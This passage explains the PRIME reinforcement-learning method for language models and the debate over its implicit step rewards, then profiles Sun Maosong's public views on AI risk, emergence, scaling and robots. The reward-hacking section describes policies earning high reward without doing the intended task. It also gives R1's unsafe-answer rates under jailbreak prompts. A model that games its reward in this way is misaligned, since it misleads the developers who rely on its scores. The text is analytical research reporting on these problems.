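In a two-token answer with $\beta = 0.1$, if the first token has probability 0.6 under the trained model and 0.3 under the reference, it gets a score of $0.1 \times \log 2$, or about +0.069. If the second has probability 0.2 under the trained model and 0.4 under the reference, it gets about −0.069. The total is zero, so the answer as a whole looks neither good nor bad, even though the two steps have different scores.

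The running total $q_t = r_1 + \dots + r_t$ also has a meaning. Consider all the ways in which the reference model could finish the answer from token $t$, and average $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over them. That quantity is simply $\pi(y)/\pi_{ref}(y)$. In the average, the reference probabilities of the continuations cancel and their probabilities under $\pi$ add up to 1, which leaves only the ratio for the part already written. Therefore

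$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{ref}(\cdot|y_{\leq t})}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

So $q_t$ is a kind of average of the final rewards still possible, and $r_t = q_t - q_{t-1}$ is how much the latest token changed it. $q_t$ approaches the ordinary average as $\beta$ grows very large and the highest possible reward as $\beta$ nears zero.

The identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the model's own scores for whole answers, but those scores could be wrong. To test them, Yuan and colleagues trained reward models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then used them to choose among 4, 16 or 64 new solutions from three models. The best version chose a correct solution 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for the team's own copy of Math-Shepherd, which took at least 38 times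 as much computing power to develop. Using the reference model's plain probabilities as scores gave 45.8%, so the extra training added 4.6 percentage points.

DPO produced the best scorer and KTO the worst, the reverse of their order in the Eurus experiments. The DPO-trained scorer's own problem-solving accuracy also fell from 45.2% to 25.8%.

### The PRIME loop

PRIME uses these step scores in reinforcement learning. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, start with three copies of one language model. One is the policy, the model that learns to solve problems. Another becomes the reward model, and the third stays frozen as the reference. Each round of training goes as follows:

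1. The policy writes several answers (normally four) to each problem in a batch.
2. A program gives each answer a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if not. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. A filter then drops some problems, depending on how many of the answers were correct.
3. The reward model and the reference together score every token. The reward model then trains on the new answers and their 1s and 0s.
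4. For each token, the algorithm adds the outcome reward to the scores of that token and all later ones.
5. The policy trains on these totals with PPO's loss, so that tokens with high totals become more likely.

In its simplest form, the total in the fourth step is

$$A_t = r_o(y) + \sum_{s=t}^{T} r_s$$

where $r_o(y)$ is the 1 or 0 from the checker. The default version also subtracts an average taken over the other answers to the same problem, so an answer benefits only if it does better than they did.

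In the two-token example, the step scores contribute 0.069 − 0.069 = 0 for the first token and −0.069 for the second. The good first token gets no credit from them because its sum includes the bad token's score. PRIME still separates the two steps, but the gap between them is half as large as in the raw scores.

### How much the step rewards add

Cui and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on 230,000 solutions written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For reinforcement learning, they collected 457,000 mathematics problems and 27,000 coding problems, leaving out proofs because they are hard to check automatically. After 592 rounds, the model averaged 48.9% on five mathematics tests, up from 32.2% before reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, built on the same base, scored 43.8%.

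According to the abstract, PRIME beat that model with 10% as much training data. This is about right for the worked solutions, of which Alibaba used 2.5 million. But in reinforcement learning, PRIME used more problems than Alibaba (150,000 against 66,000), though fewer answers to each.

Outcome rewards alone produced most of the improvement. The team also trained the model with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, RLOO, but without step rewards. In 240 rounds, this raised accuracy on AMC competition problems from 21.4% to 43.8%, while PRIME raised it to 49.2%. On the harder AIME competition, accuracy rose from 4.4% to 15.4% with outcome rewards alone and to 17.3% with PRIME. Across seven mathematics and coding tests, PRIME averaged 41.0% and outcome rewards alone averaged 36.9%.

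Still, the advantage seems real. It was 3.7 points in a run of 800 rounds, and adding PRIME to three other algorithms improved their averages by 1.7 to 3.6 points. A round took 680 seconds with PRIME instead of 531, but PRIME needed 40% as many rounds to reach the same training reward, so it took about half the time.

In another experiment, Cui and colleagues skipped the worked solutions and applied PRIME directly to the base model. Scores rose faster but levelled off after about 50 rounds, possibly because the answers had become too similar.

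### Reward hacking and DeepSeek's objections

The main danger of using a learned reward model is reward hacking, in which the policy gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. PRIME guards against this by continuing to train the reward model on the policy's latest answers. To test this, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model beforehand on about 500,000 solutions. When they froze it, its accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones started high but declined as the policy changed. When they kept updating it, its accuracy rose and the policy learned more. A reward model that began as a plain copy of the policy did even better. This is good evidence for updating the reward model, but they measured accuracy on whole answers, so the scores for single steps could still be wrong.

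In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because its researchers had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. It trained R1-Zero through reinforcement learning alone, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models and given them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the reasons given in the original report: steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs retraining.

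PRIME addresses each of these objections. It treats every token as a step, takes its labels from final answers, and retrains the reward model in every round, which takes about 150 seconds. But Cui and colleagues worked with models of up to 32 billion parameters for at most 800 rounds, while DeepSeek trained a 671-billion-parameter model for 10,400 steps. "Inevitably" is too strong a word for what DeepSeek showed, but reward hacking tends to get worse with longer training, and Cui and colleagues have not shown that PRIME's defence would hold at DeepSeek's scale.

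Cui and colleagues also argue that rewards of the form $q_t - q_{t-1}$ are a case of reward shaping, which can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. For answers of finite length, though, the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if $q$ always ends at the same value. In PRIME it ends at $r(y)$, the reward model's score for the answer, so a wrong score can still train the policy toward worse answers.

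The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that adding up the step scores also adds up their errors, and that a policy can benefit from steps with falsely high scores. A rival method, PURE, therefore uses the lowest step score instead of the sum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a reward model favors steps that merely look plausible, the policy may "learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable".

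*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that an outcome reward is a process reward with a single step. It also notes that steps can be scored without a learned model, by sampling continuations and checking their results, which leaves less for the model being trained to exploit.

### Later tests and successors

Other researchers have since tested PRIME on a model acting as an agent. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), PRIME raised two of the model's scores, one from 21.5 to 81.5 and the other from 47.3 to 91.3. So the method can work outside mathematics and code, although these gains reflect reinforcement learning as a whole, not just the step rewards. According to the same paper, PRIME applies only to tasks whose outcome is simply right or wrong.

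*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) compares PRIME with a new method, P2T, using the same starting model and training data. P2T takes its token scores from an existing reward model built to judge steps, and it outperformed PRIME. PRIME scored only 52.7% on the MATH test in this comparison, while Cui and colleagues report 79.2% on MATH-500, a subset of that test. The conditions in the two papers must have been quite different, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

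Later papers mainly criticize PRIME's step scores as unreliable. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) objects that the reward model learns from complete answers but has to score unfinished ones. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) calls the token scores noisy and scores whole turns of a conversation instead. The scores also depend on formatting. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the implicit reward model as a baseline and, for that model alone, omits the blank lines that normally separate steps, because the extra tokens would have changed the probabilities behind the scores.

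PRIME's basic idea, scoring steps without labelling them, has lasted better than its exact method. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) applies the implicit reward to machine translation, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several other ways to score steps without labels.

### Correct answers and human values

PRIME's checker compares a final answer with a known one or runs a program. It doesn't test whether a model would help with fraud, so a model that would help gets the same reward for solving an equation as one that would refuse. Better scores therefore show that the model has become more capable at these tasks, but they are no evidence that it shares anyone's values. Cui and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and their ethics statement singles out no particular social consequence of the work.

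R1-Zero is a useful test case because its rewards covered only correctness and format. Its AIME score rose fivefold, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, fell from 58.6% for the base model to 46.6%. Even this fairly basic kind of cooperation, which is not the same as having good values, did not improve along with the model's mathematics.

DeepSeek then made R1, adding training for helpfulness and safety. *DeepSeek-R1* compares it with V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. R1 solved about twice as many of the AIME problems (79.8% against 39.2%), but it also gave more unsafe answers on DeepSeek's own safety test (25.2% against 17.6%). With jailbreak prompts, the unsafe rate rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. An external filter cut R1's rate to 8.5% without jailbreak prompts and 4.3% with them, but people who download the model don't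 get that filter automatically. The two models also differ in other parts of their training, so the reasoning rewards may not be why R1 gave more unsafe answers.

The Eurus reward model scored 67.7% on the safety part of RewardBench when trained on UltraInteract and UltraFeedback. Adding about 3,000 pairs on harmful requests from UltraSafety raised the score to 80.7%.

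## Public statements on risk, ethics and China's AI strategy

When speaking alone in public, Sun mostly discusses what large models can do, how far they will scale and where China should put its effort. The longest discussion of risk under Sun's name is *The Social Opportunities and Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2024 article by Chen Huimin, Liu Zhiyuan and Sun in a Chinese computing journal. It describes four dangers that language models pose to society. According to the contribution statement, Chen, of Tsinghua's journalism school, chose the topic and wrote the article, while Liu and Sun helped plan it, gave advice and revised the text. Sun presumably agrees with the article, but the arguments may well have started with Chen.

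### Four social risks: a joint position

Chen and colleagues call the first danger information pollution. Language models state falsehoods, especially in specialised fields such as law and medicine. Sun's laboratory worked on false statements about images in RLHF-V. People can also coax harmful text out of language models despite their built-in rules. Such text costs almost nothing to produce, and Chen and colleagues expect it to become cheaper and more convincing, and therefore harder to regulate.

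Chen and colleagues also warn that control of large models could end up with a few companies at home and a few great powers abroad, because only organisations with enough data and computing power can build them. On employment, they cite an OpenAI estimate that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half.

The legal and ethical problems on Chen and colleagues' list are copyright, privacy, academic honesty and liability for harm a model does. The last danger is to "ideological security" (意识形态安全), a standard term in Chinese politics. They argue that a model absorbs the biases in its training text and in the human feedback used to tune it, and that the leading models are mostly American and trained mostly on English text. They cite research that found models linking Muslims with violence, and other research that found factual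 and political errors about China. They also fear that foreign services could collect data from Chinese users, and that hostile governments could flood public debate with false and unfavourable claims.

The article expresses less concern about China's own use of the models. The opportunities it lists include more precisely targeted international communication and simulations that predict how publicity will work at home and abroad. Although the hostile campaigns it describes differ in involving falsehoods, they use much the same technique.

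The argument about feedback also applies to Sun's work on UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4. If feedback passes on the biases of whoever gives it, a Chinese model trained on UltraFeedback picks up some of OpenAI's biases. The article discusses human feedback and doesn't mention this case.

Chen and colleagues regard bans on ChatGPT as a temporary reaction to risks that nobody can yet estimate. They prefer to channel the technology instead of damming it up (以疏代堵), with rules for people and technical limits for machines. They say engineers should work with lawyers and ethicists on standards for research and use. They also say developers should test models for ethical and ideological risks, build constraints into them, and detect and block outside attacks, which the laboratory studies in its backdoor research. They note that OpenAI spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more reliable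 after its training ended in August 2022.

These proposals don't specify what safety test result should stop a release, or who would decide. To address concentrated power, the article recommends job training and calls for China to build models of ChatGPT's standard under its own control. Such models would reduce dependence on American companies, but a handful of Chinese companies could end up with the same power.

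The article doesn't discuss models escaping human control or causing human extinction. A brief search found no statement by Sun alone on misuse, regulation, loss of control or extinction.

### Can anyone foresee emergence?

In July 2023, Sun did raise one issue that also worries many safety researchers. Jin (2023) reported in *Basic Scientific Breakthroughs Are Key to LLM Development, AI Expert Says*, for the business news service Yicai Global, that Sun said it was still unclear how ChatGPT works. Sun added that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted not knowing. He drew a conclusion about research policy rather than about whether to rely on such systems. Once scientists understand the mechanism, he said, they will probably be able to overcome the limits of current models and develop the theory behind the next generation, so basic science and talent would decide whether China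 caught up.

Sun returned to the subject on 10 December 2025 at MEET2026, an industry conference run by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). *Big Tech Can Scale, Others Should Focus on Vertical Applications*, Sharma's English account of the speech, mixes in Sharma's own advice to companies, so Sun's main arguments are easier to establish than the exact words. Sun told the audience that new capabilities generally emerge as models and their training data grow, and that nobody can predict when or why this will happen. A project may look unremarkable for years and then far surpass its competitors. Sun found this both the most charming and the most perplexing thing about large models.

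*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), which Sun co-wrote with Hu Shengding and others, gives some reason to doubt this. They argue that many jumps in ability look sudden only because the tests are too coarse. If a small model solves a programming problem once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 100 attempts will almost always record a zero. A model six times better will usually get a zero too, so the test misses the improvement. Their method, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers until the model has succeeded a set number of times, then divides the successes by the attempts. With enough computing power, it can measure even a tiny success rate.

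Measured this way, performance on some tasks followed a smooth curve:

$$-\log P(N) = c\,N^{-\alpha}$$

$P$ is the success rate, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit on small models. Suppose each doubling in size cuts the left-hand side by a fifth. A success rate of 0.01% then rises to 0.06%, 0.3%, 0.9%, 2.3%, 4.9% and 8.9% with successive doublings. An ordinary test would show almost nothing for the first few models and then a sudden rise, although the same rule holds throughout.

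Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used such a curve to predict how well it would write code, and were off by only 0.05%. But they also found tasks on which performance rose faster than the curve predicts, which they call accelerated emergence. The model was also small, and the method works only if a test already exists and small models sometimes pass it. So Sun's claim is too strong for a known task with a checkable answer. It is more plausible for abilities that nobody has thought to test, and for the commercial question Sun was discussing, whether a very expensive model will be worth the money.

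### Scaling, computing power and China's choices

Sun's argument about strategy starts from this uncertainty. Scaling laws describe how models improve with more parameters, data and computing power. Sun expects this improvement to level off at some point, as it does in most information systems, unless something new emerges. Sun cited figures from the French newspaper *Les Echos* that OpenAI had about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and planned to have 250 by 2033, at a cost of up to 10 trillion dollars before electricity. Powering that would take more than 250 average nuclear reactors, which each supply less than one gigawatt. Whoever makes such an investment could get a generation ahead if a new capability emerges, but would otherwise lose the money.

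Sun advised splitting the work, quoting 致广大而尽精微 (roughly "reach for the vast and master the minute"), a phrase from the *Doctrine of the Mean*, a Confucian classic. In Sharma's account, "the vast" is the American strategy of using hundreds of thousands or even millions of graphics processors. Sun thought a few of China's best-funded teams should follow this strategy so that the country isn't left behind if it works, while most companies should "master the minute" by building AI for particular industries on top of open-source models. Sun warned these companies not to expect quick results from an off-the-shelf model, because some industries may need new algorithms.

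Sun had already told Jin in 2023 that Chinese models should concentrate on specific sectors, but Sun's view of the gap with the United States changed. In 2023 Sun said that ChatGPT had widened the gap and that six months of catching up had brought no qualitative change. By December 2025 Sun considered the gap in language models small.

Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who leads the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI, was less optimistic. At a Tsinghua-backed summit in early 2026, Tang said the gap "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Both could be right, since a gap can be small on public tests without shrinking, and American companies may have better models they haven't released.

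Another paper with Sun's name on it bears on the question of computing power. *Densing Law of LLMs*, which Xiao Chaojun, Sun and colleagues first posted in 2024, measures how much capability a model gets out of each parameter. The team trains a family of reference models and works out how large a reference model would have to be to match the model under test. The density is then

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{N}$$

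where $N$ is the model's actual number of parameters and $\hat{N}$ is the size of the matching reference model. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density among open models had doubled about every three and a half months. At that rate, a capability that takes 100 billion parameters today will take about 9 billion in a year.

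If the trend continues, it supports Sun's advice to most companies, because they can wait a year and run something close to today's best model on much cheaper hardware. It helps frontier teams less, because a company with a million processors can use the same improvements in a much larger model. The law is also based on parameter count, which largely determines the cost of running a model but doesn't include the cost of training it. Developers often improve a small model by training it on far more text, so a dense model can still be expensive to produce. The measurements also depend on benchmarks, and a model trained on the test questions will look denser than it is. Liu Zhiyuan, another author, co-founded a company that sells small models, so there is good reason to want outside checks, though not to dismiss the result.

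Open source also only partly addresses the concern about power in Sun's article with Chen and Liu. It lets many more people use and adapt a model, but under Sun's plan only a few rich teams would try to train frontier models.

### Exams and robots

Sun also made two testable forecasts at MEET2026. One was that within a few years, machines would be able to handle any exam with standard answers. Sun's main example was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Sun said top human experts might score five points out of 100, while current models scored 30 or 40. The comparison slightly overstates the machines' advantage, because specialists wrote the questions and no one person is a specialist in everything.

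Still, the trend supported Sun's prediction. The first models tested on the exam, in early 2025, scored under 10%, so scores had at least tripled by the time of the talk. Most of the questions remained unsolved, but Sun had allowed several years for models to improve.

Sun's other forecast was that humanoid robots would not be able to do fairly complex, open-ended real-world tasks on their own within five years, such as looking after old people at home. The summary at the top of Sharma's account has a softer version, "almost impossible" within "the next few years".

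Sun reasoned that language suits next-token prediction unusually well. Text is a single sequence of separate words, most of which have only a few meanings. An image has no such natural units. A small black square could be part of a coat, the corner of a desk or a swarm of ants. Video adds time, and a robot has to handle three dimensions of space as well as time in a changing world. Sun also saw no clear technical route to a good "world model", an internal model of how the physical world behaves.

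This explains why robots are harder than chatbots, but it doesn't show that the method must fail. Words are ambiguous too, and language models use context to resolve the ambiguity. An image model can do the same with a black square. The shortage of data may be the bigger obstacle. Trillions of words were already on the internet for free, but someone has to record a robot's movements.

Sun expected robots to do much better at single, simple tasks in limited settings, and added that they needn't be humanoid. Results from 2026 fit this fairly well. Xinmin Weekly (2026) reported in March that wheeled robots from the Chinese company AgiBot were working in factories at close to 70 to 80% of human ability, but didn't explain how this was measured.

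Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, told the World Robot Conference in August 2026 that models could reach nearly 100% success in a fixed setting after enough data collection and training. Wang said success fell sharply when the objects or surroundings changed, and that this was true of robots worldwide. *2026世界机器人大会 专题* (Wu, Lu et al., 2026) also reports Wang's test for a real breakthrough, which is a robot that can do about 80% of daily tasks in an unfamiliar home on spoken instructions. Wang thought this might take two to three years at best and five to ten at worst.

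Public demonstrations are poor evidence that humanoid robots are ready for general use. Humanoid robots performed kung fu at China's televised Spring Festival Gala in 2026, and a speaker quoted by Xinmin Weekly called it a large-scale public test of reliability. The performance tested balance and coordination under pressure, but a stage is a controlled environment, as Liu (2026) points out in *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?*, and engineers still have to close the gap between the stage and general use. AgiBot and other makers shipped about 18,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but these sales don't settle the question either, because a customer can buy a robot for research, for shows or for a single repeated job.

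Sun's five-year forecast runs until December 2030, so it would be wrong if Wang Xingxing's best case came true, but not if his worst case did. Wang He, who founded another robot company, Galbot, is more optimistic. Wu and colleagues report that he expects robotics to have its "ChatGPT moment" in 2028. Both founders have an interest in short timelines, but Wang Xingxing told TechNode (2026) in February that limited generalisation, low production yields for core components and a lack of standard uses were still bottlenecks.

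Sun's forecast has held after one year, but this is weak evidence for it because hardly anyone expected a robot carer by the end of 2026. Sun also said that robots might gain more freedom, even in fairly open settings, if a new capability emerges. This exception is consistent with Sun's view of emergence, but it makes the forecast harder to refute.

### Poetry, the humanities and education

Sun described the robot problem partly in philosophical terms, saying that large models are very good at "speech", have perhaps 70 to 80% of "knowledge", and are weak at "action". The percentage is figurative. Sun added that the models' knowledge is unsystematic and that they aren't aware of what they know. Sun said the goal should be the "unity of knowledge and action" (知行合一), a phrase from the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who held that people who fail to act on what they know don't truly know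 it. Distinguishing action from speech and knowledge is useful because a model can describe how to lift an old person out of bed without being able to do it.

Sun's interest in the classics also led to Jiuge (九歌), a program that writes classical Chinese poetry. According to labindex, he led its development in 2015. Classical forms are a good test for a language program because many of their rules are strict. A regulated quatrain, for example, has four lines of five or seven characters each, a rhyme scheme and a fixed pattern of tones. A computer can check all of these rules more easily than it can assess whether the poem is good. The same difficulty in assessing quality led the laboratory to preference data for chat models.

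In a 2019 paper on Jiuge, Guo Zhipeng, Yi Xiaoyuan, Sun, Chen Huimin and colleagues argue that a machine should assist people in writing poetry and not replace them. A user gives Jiuge keywords, a passage of text or a picture and gets a draft. The user can then repeatedly change any part that doesn't work, and Jiuge rewrites the rest to fit. This was also a joint view, and it dates from before ChatGPT, when programs needed more human help than they do now.

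By June 2026, Sun was describing a much bigger change. In a talk reported by 科技日报, Sun said that language models could generate language powerfully and understand open-ended language fairly well, which only humans had been able to do before. The report opens with the remark that nothing like it had happened since Pangu, the giant of Chinese myth, separated heaven and earth. According to the headline, the deeper you are, the more likely you are to outrun AI, but it names no speaker, so the advice may not be Sun's.

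The article with Chen and Liu covers education in more detail. Chen and colleagues want universities to train specialists who can build models and others who can apply them in particular industries, and they want current workers to learn to use AI. They also call for people with abilities that complement the machines', such as critical thinking, creativity and complex problem-solving. They wrote this when GPT-4 was new, and models have since become much better at solving complex problems, so that part of the advice is now the most outdated.
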